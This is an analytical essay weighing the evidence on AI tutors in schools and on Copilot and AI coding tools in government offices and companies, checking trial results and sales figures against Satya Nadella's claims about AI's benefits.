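An AI tutor looks better when the teaching students would otherwise get is weak. In Sierra Leone, average scores in the comparison classes barely changed during the trial, though nine weeks of ordinary lessons would add only about 0.04 or 0.05 standard deviations at the rate implied by the "years of schooling" figure. In Tennessee, 14 of the 18 schools used other math software in at least some of the comparison sessions, so Khanmigo was compared with a reasonably good alternative. In Nigeria, the classes took place after school, and students may have gained simply from having extra English lessons with a teacher.

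This explanation fits older research, in which practice software had its largest effects where it replaced especially weak instruction. A third group of classes in Sierra Leone, following the same lesson plan in pairs with a good textbook, could have tested it directly. The difference between those classes and the Gemini classes would have shown what the AI added.

Students in the Gemini classes used the tutor for about 15 hours on average. In Tennessee, 96% of students tried Khanmigo at least once, but the median student sent it a message on only a third of the days they practiced and in 17% of the sessions where they made a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on suggested prompts, and about one in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

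In January 2026, Khan Academy set Khanmigo to open automatically, but students messaged it no more than before. Philip Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat the problem is that most students don't use it the way a keen student would use a tutor. Other programs have also had low use. In one described by LA School Report, students were supposed to spend an hour a week but averaged about two minutes in one district and five in another.

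Keen students both use a tutor more and learn more, so a link between use and learning doesn't show that the tutor helped. Barshay describes a study of 6,000 middle schoolers in Arizona in which those who solved at least two problems a week with a tutor called Goblins scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar students who used it less or not at all. The regular users may have been more motivated.

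*Teaching with Gemini* also overstates its evidence about hours of use. It says that the more students used Gemini, "the more they benefited", and estimates a gain of 0.016 for each hour. But the researchers randomly assigned only whether classes used Gemini, not how many hours they used it. The hourly figure is roughly the overall gain divided by the average number of hours (0.26 ÷ 15 is about 0.017), so it can't show whether the tenth hour helped as much as the first.

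Students can learn less when an AI tutor does their thinking for them, as the GPT-4 experiment found. In Maryland, about 74% of requests to the assistant were for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on the student's own work. In Sierra Leone, by contrast, 2% of Gemini's messages gave a direct solution and 76% contained a guiding question. These figures are approximate because another Gemini model classified the messages. The share of conversations aimed at getting answers fell from 25% in the first week to 1% in the second-to-last week. Students may have learned that asking for the answer didn't work, or teachers may have got better at writing the opening prompts.

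These differences may matter, but only a trial that randomly varies how the tutor behaves can show that they do. The GPT-4 experiment was such a trial. More recently, *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) compared practice software with and without an AI tutor. The tutor helped students correct a mistake on their next attempt, but there was weaker evidence that they remembered more on a later test.

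AI can probably teach well enough once a student is paying attention. In *StudentBench* (2026), people preparing for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school, learned about as much from AI tutors as from human ones. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in which 165 British students did at least as well with an AI tutor as with a human, although expert tutors checked every message before it was sent. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) puts the average effect in 14 other experiments at 0.19 standard deviations. Many such studies are short, and someone else makes sure that the student starts the conversation, whereas schools have to arrange that themselves every day.

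The best argument for continuing to try AI tutors is their low cost. Good human tutoring raises achievement by about 0.3 standard deviations, but often costs several thousand dollars per student per year. The Tennessee program cost about $15. At $3,000 per student, human tutoring costs $1,000 for each gain of 0.1 standard deviations, compared with around $20 for Khan Academy and Khanmigo. The $15 doesn't cover the teacher or the classroom, which the school was already paying for, and much of the gain may come from ordinary practice. Even so, a small improvement is well worth that price.

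### Who gains most?

In Sierra Leone, students who were already good at math gained the most from Gemini. The researchers' estimate works out to

gain = 0.25 + 0.195 × starting score,

where the starting score is in standard deviations above or below the average. A student one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45, while a student one below gained about 0.06. The average gain for this pair is still 0.25, but the gap between them grew by 0.39.

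The benefits also differed by age, with grade 8 students gaining about 0.35 and grade 7 students doing slightly worse with Gemini than without it. This may partly reflect prior knowledge, since grade 8 students had probably learned more math to begin with. The researchers suspect that poor reading holds weaker students back, but students with better initial reading scores gained no more from Gemini than the others. However, nearly all the students read poorly, which makes a difference hard to detect.

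Other trials found that weaker students gained more. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (2025) reports an experiment with 334 university students in which AI tutoring raised exam scores by 0.23 standard deviations on average. The gains were largest for students who knew less at the start and for those who were better at managing their own study.

The Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight* describes a trial of personalized practice that had a similar result. Every student had the same AI tutor, but for some the software also chose each problem to suit their level. Those students scored 0.15 higher on a final exam without AI. Beginners gained most, and students at less selective schools gained more than those at elite ones, according to AEI's *AI works in education when it makes learning harder not easier*. A student who hasn't understood fractions gets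 little from discussing ratios with a tutor, so this result suggests a remedy for the problem in Sierra Leone, where each class worked on one topic at a time.

In Tennessee, there was no clear difference between groups of students, but all were behind in math, so the trial provides little evidence about the gap between strong and weak students. The estimated losses in Maryland were more than twice as large for students whose parents hadn't gone to college, although the doubts about the overall result apply to this comparison too. In its own review of the research, Microsoft (2025) reported that AI has helped students with disabilities but acknowledged that it can also keep the weakest students behind.

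Nadella has said that AI's benefits need to spread evenly. Gemini's results in Sierra Leone meet that condition between countries, because students in one of the world's poorest school systems got a large benefit from a new technology. The benefit was uneven within the classroom, where weaker students gained less than their classmates. A weak student who gains 0.06 is no worse off in math, but she now has less chance of getting into the next school if places are limited and exam scores decide who gets them.

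## AI assistants in government offices and companies

The last two outcomes on Nadella's Davos list were a more efficient public sector and more competitive companies. Office workers who have Microsoft's Copilot tend to say it saves them around 25 minutes a day, but there is little evidence that their employers get more done as a result. Programmers who use AI produce much more code, but only a small part of that increase reaches finished software, and people don't seem to be using more new apps.

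### How British civil servants saved 26 minutes a day

From October to December 2024, the British government gave 20,000 staff in 12 organizations a license for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and Teams. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reported that users saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 13 working days a year. Microsoft called this "a significant productivity boost when scaled across the public workforce".

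The 26-minute figure comes from a survey near the end of the trial. Staff chose a range for the time they saved each day, from less than five minutes to more than an hour, and the analysts averaged the midpoints. They counted "more than an hour" as 60 minutes, which is cautious. But nobody timed the work, and the analysts warned readers to treat the figure with care.

The people who answered the survey were also keener on Copilot than the other license holders. Only 2% of them had never used it, while about 20% of all license holders hadn't used it in the previous month. The survey drew 7,115 responses for 20,000 licenses, so if everyone who didn't respond had saved no time, the average would be 26 × 7,115 ÷ 20,000, or about 9 minutes. That is too low, since some people who happily use a tool still ignore surveys about it, but the true average is probably below 26 minutes.

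### The department that looked more closely

One of the 12 organizations, the Department for Business and Trade, did its own evaluation of its 1,000 licenses. *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) found no good evidence of higher productivity, so it is often contrasted with the cross-government result. The two evaluations covered the same product in the same months, and their findings on minutes saved are closer than the contrast suggests.

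The department asked its license holders to keep a diary for a week, and 32% returned one. For each task, they recorded how long it took with Copilot and guessed how long it would have taken without it. They also said whether they had used the result and whether they would normally have done the task at all.

Suppose someone thinks a briefing would have taken her two hours without Copilot, and it took half an hour with it. The analysts counted that as 1.5 hours saved. If she threw the draft away, they counted half an hour lost, because she had spent that time on something she didn't use. They also counted half an hour lost if she wrote the briefing only because she had Copilot.

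This made a big difference for some tasks:

| Task | Hours saved, as reported | After removing unused results | After also removing extra tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyzing data | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Summarizing research | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Summarizing meetings | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Making presentations | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
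| Writing an email | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Scheduling | 0 | −0.5 | −0.6 |

The last column is probably a bit harsh, because the method counts a meeting summary as pure waste if nobody would otherwise have written one. Such a summary may still be useful to someone who missed the meeting.

Even so, multiplying each adjusted saving by the number of times people recorded the task gives roughly 610 hours across about 320 diaries. That is nearly two hours a week each, or 23 minutes a working day. This is close to the cross-government figure, so the disagreement is about how valuable the saved time is.

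The department also watched 11 people do set tasks, six with Copilot and five without. Those with Copilot summarized reports more accurately and in under 13 minutes, compared with nearly 42. But they took about four and a half minutes longer to analyze data in Excel and made more mistakes, although the diaries had reported a time saving there. They made slides almost eight minutes faster, but the slides were worse. Eleven people spread over four tasks are too few to settle anything, since one skilled Excel user could reverse the result. Still, the mismatch with the diaries is a reason for caution about asking people to guess how long a task would have taken without Copilot.

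### Minutes are an input

The department found no "robust evidence" that saved time led to more output, but it said that this wasn't a key aim and that it had collected little data on the question, so the finding is only weak evidence against a productivity gain. Colleagues without Copilot hadn't noticed any improvement in the people who had it. Some users said they spent the saved time on more strategic work, while others used it for training or a lunchtime walk.

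Using 23 minutes for a lunchtime walk doesn't make government more efficient in the sense Nadella meant, although it is a good use of the time and an employer that wants to keep its staff may be glad to pay for it. To become more efficient in his sense, a department has to do more work with the same people or the same work with fewer. Twenty-six minutes is just under 6% of a 7.5-hour day, so an office of 100 caseworkers could in principle decide about 6% more cases. If it decides the same number as before, taxpayers are paying extra for the licenses and getting the same output.

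A department could measure this directly and fairly easily by choosing by lot which teams of caseworkers get Copilot, then counting how many cases each team closes per week and how many of its decisions are overturned on appeal. The British evaluations did neither. A longer trial at the Department for Work and Pensions covered 3,549 staff from October 2024 to March 2025. Smith's *UK government trial finds Microsoft 365 Copilot boosts job satisfaction* describes the trial's benefits as task efficiency, job satisfaction and "perceived work quality". These findings are useful, but someone waiting for a benefit payment would want to know whether it came sooner.

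Much larger claims now rest on the same kind of number. In July 2026, Nadella told investors that NHS England was rolling out Copilot to 505,000 clinicians and staff after a trial showed it saved staff an average of 43 minutes a day, according to Microsoft's transcript (2026). He didn't say how the trial measured this. If all 505,000 saved that much, the health service would gain about 362,000 hours a day, equivalent to some 48,000 full-time staff. A gain of that size should be visible in waiting times or the number of patients treated, so the rollout will be a good test of whether self-reported time savings are accurate.

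Some benefits don't depend on output. Neurodiverse staff at the Department for Business and Trade were more satisfied with Copilot than their colleagues, and one with ADHD said it had "levelled the playing field". A person with a hearing disability said they could relax a little in meetings instead of straining to catch every word. Most staff liked the tool, but some limited their use of their free licenses because they were worried about the environmental impact of AI.

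### A randomized trial at 66 companies

The best evidence on office work comes from *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), which reports a trial that measured what people did instead of asking them. Between September 2023 and October 2024, Microsoft worked with 66 large firms to give Copilot to a randomly chosen half of 7,137 workers. The researchers, three from Microsoft and one from Harvard Business School, then used six months of data from Outlook, Teams and Word to compare how the two groups spent their time.

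Workers who got a Copilot license spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email, about 16 minutes a working day. Most people quote the larger saving of 3.6 hours a week, or 31% of email time, for regular users, meaning those who used Copilot in more than half the weeks. That figure is correct only if the whole saving came from the roughly 36% of workers who became regular users because they got a license (1.3 ÷ 0.36 ≈ 3.6). Occasional users probably saved some time too, in which case 3.6 is too high. The 1.3 hours is the safer number for a company deciding whether to buy licenses for everyone.

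People also finished their documents faster, perhaps by 5% to 25%. They did not write significantly more documents, and they spent as long in meetings as before, although they used Copilot most in Teams.

*Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper, suggests a reason for the meetings result. If AI takes the notes and makes meetings more useful, people may hold more of them instead of clearing their calendars. A count of hours would miss that benefit. Another possible reason is that nobody can shorten a meeting alone. A worker can choose to skim a summary of an email thread, but she needs everyone in the room to agree to finish half an hour early.

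The researchers couldn't tell whether the companies gained, because they had data on how long people spent in each program but not on what people produced. The time saved on email let regular users set aside about four more hours a week of uninterrupted time, which seems likely to help. But the researchers found no sign that workers took on new responsibilities.

The study also covered an early version of Copilot, at firms that could buy at most 300 licenses each. In the last two months of the study, only about 37% of workers with Copilot used it in a given week. Nadella says user satisfaction doubled over the three quarters to July 2026, so a trial of the current product could well show a larger effect.

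### What happened when a company told its programmers to double their output

Programming should be a better test of AI than email, because AI is very good at it and companies keep detailed records of the results. In randomized trials with 4,867 developers, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) found that those with an early tool, which finished lines of code as they typed, completed 26% more tasks. The estimate was imprecise, with a plausible range of about 6% to 46%. Current tools can write whole features on their own.

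In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers until April 2026.

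The study found that the company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers went from about 21 pull requests a month to 44. The order itself seems to have had little effect, because output barely changed when the officer gave it. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and then kept growing with continued use.

AI probably didn't cause the whole doubling. He and his colleagues compared each developer's output with their own past output, and with that of coworkers whose use of AI hadn't changed over the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two stricter methods give increases of roughly 14% to 18%, which could be due to chance, though those methods tend to miss gains that build gradually.

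Developers don't appear to have inflated their numbers by splitting changes into smaller ones, as people sometimes do to meet a boss's target. The typical pull request nearly doubled in size, and work on features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance. Developers also worked slightly more days, but that explains at most a fifth of the gain.

The number of pull requests more than tripled, partly because the company was growing, while the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to review. The share of changes that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got a written comment from a human fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that AI reviewed rose from 19% to 84%.

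Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes than before. This is reassuring about obvious mistakes, but it is weaker evidence about slow damage, such as code that works today but that no one at the company will understand next year. Bug fixes per developer also grew faster than features (2.6 times compared with 2.1), and the records don't show whether the bugs were old or had been introduced by AI.

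The company's spending on its main AI coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months, and its spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. If a developer costs $15,000 a month to employ, $856 is under 6% of that, which would be cheap for a 46% increase in useful work. But nobody measured whether the work was useful. He et al. say they can show that the company shipped more code, but not what the code was worth to its customers.

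### From code to software that people use

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tried to follow the gains further by studying more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools.

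The effect shrinks at almost every step toward a finished product:

| What they counted | Output with all types of AI tool, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. Lines of code are the least informative figure, because AI can be wordy and good programmers often improve a program by deleting code. The gap between the increases in commits and releases is more informative, since developers decide to make both.

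Developers may adopt a tool because they are about to start something big, which would make the tool look better than it is. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by running the same comparison on coding tools that don't use AI, and they found no sign that adopters were speeding up before adopting. I trust the pattern across the table more than any one number in it, since the same bias should affect every row to some extent.

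They then looked at four places where people get software, including Apple's and Google's app stores. More new apps have appeared since mid-2025, but people's total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of the four. A growing share of new apps never finds even a small audience. Either many of the new apps aren't very good, or people haven't discovered the good ones yet. None of the four includes software that companies write for their own use, which may be where most of the value is.

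### Why the gains shrink

Making software requires both code and human work, such as testing the code and deciding what is worth building. If AI writes more code but people can't test it any faster, the extra code has to wait. Economists call the slow step a weak link.

Demirer and colleagues estimated how easily one can replace the other. Their elasticity of substitution is 0.25, where zero would mean that extra code is useless without extra effort. A simplified version of their model, with a single stage and equal weight on each ingredient, is

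output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3).

Code and effort both start at 1, so output does too. If code rises to 2.8 and effort stays the same, output rises to only 1.24. Even with unlimited code, output would not exceed 1.26. But if code rose to 2.8 and people's testing and reviewing also became twice as productive, output would reach 2.27. So once AI has made code plentiful, a company gains far more from speeding up the human steps than from getting still more code.

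Gains shrink further when measured across the whole economy. The 1.3 hours a week that Copilot saved on email is a little over 3% of a 40-hour week. If half of that time goes into extra work, each worker produces 1.6% more. If workers like these earn 40% of all wages, the economy gets a one-time gain of around 0.65%. This would be hard to detect, because national productivity figures often move by more than that from one year to the next. The estimate also assumes that every office worker has the tool.

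Evidence from whole labor markets is consistent with small effects so far. Dillon and colleagues cite research in Denmark by the economists Humlum and Vestergaard, who found that workers had widely adopted chatbots but that their earnings and hours hadn't measurably changed. The executives in PwC's January survey, most of whom reported no benefit from AI, may have been describing the same small effects from the employer's side. Neither result is very surprising if people save a few minutes here and there and nobody reorganizes work around the time saved.

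Programming could matter more than its size suggests if other industries use the extra software to raise their output. That hasn't clearly happened yet, but it would take time, and the tools are improving quickly. In the GitHub data, commits rose 40% with tools that complete a line of code, 140% once developers added agents that work alongside them, and 180% with agents that work alone. The data end in the first half of 2026 and miss the newest models, so I wouldn't assume the 30% figure for releases will hold for long.

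### Is the problem how companies work?

Nadella attributes disappointing results to companies adding AI to old routines when they need to redesign the work and give the AI what they know. *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience* (Millward, 2026) reported that by July 2026 he was describing this as each company's need for its "own learning machine", with AI models as only one input. His explanation has considerable merit.

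It fits the history of computers. He and colleagues point to research showing that companies' heavy spending on information technology from the 1970s to the 1990s raised productivity only where they also reorganized work, trained people and let more of them make decisions. It also fits the weak-link model. In *AI boosts worker productivity*, Eastwood reports that Demirer says the results reflect workflows from before AI. Demirer suggests smaller teams and more people on the final steps.

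The Copilot trial also provides some support. Employees changed only what they could change without needing others to agree. The company an employee worked for predicted their Copilot use better than their previous work habits did. Workers used it in 75% of weeks at the company with the highest use and 6% at the company with the lowest. But this doesn't show that the companies that used Copilot more got more done.

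A simpler explanation is that nobody asks people to do anything with the time they save. The two explanations overlap, but they call for different remedies. A company with a workflow problem needs to rebuild the workflow, perhaps with help from Microsoft. But if saving 16 or 26 minutes a day only makes the workday slightly easier, a manager has to set higher targets or employ fewer people, and a better AI system won't make that decision for her. The British trials look more like this second case, as does the Copilot trial, in which people finished documents faster without writing more.

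Giving AI more context may also help less than Nadella expects. Copilot could already search the emails and documents that each British civil servant was allowed to see, and policy staff still complained that it struggled with nuance. Nadella means something more ambitious than access to files, though, such as a system that learns from a company's past decisions. The programmers' records are weak evidence that context matters, since AI raised output by 44% in the company's newer code but only 12% in its older code, where a newcomer would need to know the most history. But the newer code also used more modern technology, which may be easier for AI to work with.

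Neither explanation covers the app stores. If people don't want more apps, or can't find them, no redesign of the developer's office will help.

Ordering people to use AI doesn't seem to be enough either. At the software company, practice mattered more than the order to double output. He and colleagues also cite interviews with developers, which found that raising expectations without giving people time to learn the tools can undermine the gain the company wanted. That is a problem for the bluntest version of Nadella's advice, that every firm has to start by using AI, though he also stressed training.

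No direct test has yet separated the effect of AI from the effect of redesigning work around it. When a company does both and improves, the redesign might have worked without the AI. Cutting three layers of approval, for example, speeds up most work with or without AI. Researchers would need to compare teams given AI, a redesign, both or neither. If Nadella is right, the teams given both should gain much more than the gains from AI alone and redesign alone added together.

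Microsoft is unusually well placed to run this test. In July it launched a division called Frontier Co., which places 6,000 engineers and industry experts inside customers' businesses to build AI systems with them. It had already completed more than 330 such projects for 164 customers. If more companies want help than it can serve at once, it could agree with them on a measure of output, choose at random who goes first, and compare those companies with the ones still waiting. The hospital trial of AI note-taking in Wisconsin worked this way. At present, customers who ask whether redesign is worthwhile mostly get examples chosen by the company that sells it.

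### More productive isn't the same as more competitive

Nadella asked for AI to make companies more competitive, but it can't give all of them an advantage over each other. A bank that processes loans 10% more cheaply can take business from its rivals, but if every bank cuts its costs by the same amount, competition should pass most of the saving on to borrowers. That would be better for the public, and arguably a better case for social permission, though individual banks wouldn't see it as a success.

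In the June essay, Nadella answers that each company should build something its rivals can't buy. This makes sense for the company, but the gains would go mainly to firms with good private data and the money to use it. Nadella said at Davos that he wanted small firms to benefit as well as large ones.

Microsoft's own revenue per employee rose by about a fifth in the year to June 2026, as revenue grew 18% and headcount fell 2%. Hardly any of that increase can be credited to AI making its staff faster. Revenue grew largely because customers rented more of Microsoft's computers, and the company spent $41 billion in a single quarter on buildings and equipment to supply them. Revenue per employee is a crude measure of productivity, since a company that replaces labor with a very large amount of capital will always look good on it.

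### Do companies think Copilot is worth paying for?

Sales are a different kind of evidence, because a company that pays for Copilot presumably expects to gain from it. Microsoft reported 15 million paid seats (licenses for one person each) for Microsoft 365 Copilot early in 2026, 20 million in the spring and over 30 million in July. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Azure Tops $100 Billion As Microsoft Reports FY26 Q4 Results* (2026) estimated that the July figure was about 6.5% of everyone with a paid Microsoft 365 license, after three years of heavy promotion.

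Demand doubled in six months but is still low. The rapid growth is hard to explain if customers found the product useless, especially since many were buying more. The number of customers with over 50,000 seats grew more than sevenfold in a year.

The low share is hard to explain if the reported time savings are real. Suppose a seat costs $30 a month and an hour of an employee's time costs $40. Copilot would then pay for itself by saving 45 minutes a month. At 26 minutes a day, it would save nearly nine hours a month, worth about $350, which should easily justify buying it for every employee, yet most companies have not done so. One possible reason is that finance directors don't believe a saved minute is worth a minute's pay, and the evidence from Britain gives them some reason for doubt.

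Some companies also prefer a rival assistant or worry about security. Many people with a Microsoft 365 license work in shops or warehouses and rarely write documents, so the share among office workers must be higher than 6.5%.

The growth may also make Copilot look somewhat better than it is. Big deals tend to close in the last quarter of Microsoft's financial year, when discounts are common. Microsoft also sells Copilot in a more expensive bundle called E7, so customers who buy it for its security features get Copilot too. EY alone bought E7 for 400,000 employees. EY and KPMG, another large customer, advise other companies on AI, so they have a reason to be seen using it.

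A paid seat may also go unused. In October, Microsoft gave no new number of Copilot users but said that daily users had risen by nearly 50% in three months and more than fivefold in a year, according to *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026). Without a starting number, nobody outside the company can tell how many people with a seat open Copilot on a normal day. The base Microsoft could still sell Copilot to was also growing, and had reached 470 million paid Microsoft 365 seats by then, according to *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results* (Redmond, 2026).

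Microsoft is moving toward charging customers for usage on top of a fee per seat. Nadella says this ties spending "directly to the value these agents deliver". Usage should be a better test of usefulness than the number of seats, because a company that gets nothing from an AI agent can stop running it. But usage charges measure consumption, which can be a very poor guide to benefit. The software company's AI bill rose about twentyfold while its developers' output rose by 70% over the same months.

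The meter was also due to be on by default for small businesses from December 1, 2026, with a preset monthly limit that they could lower to zero. Microsoft's revenue will not show which of them pay because the agents are worth it and which pay because they never changed the setting.
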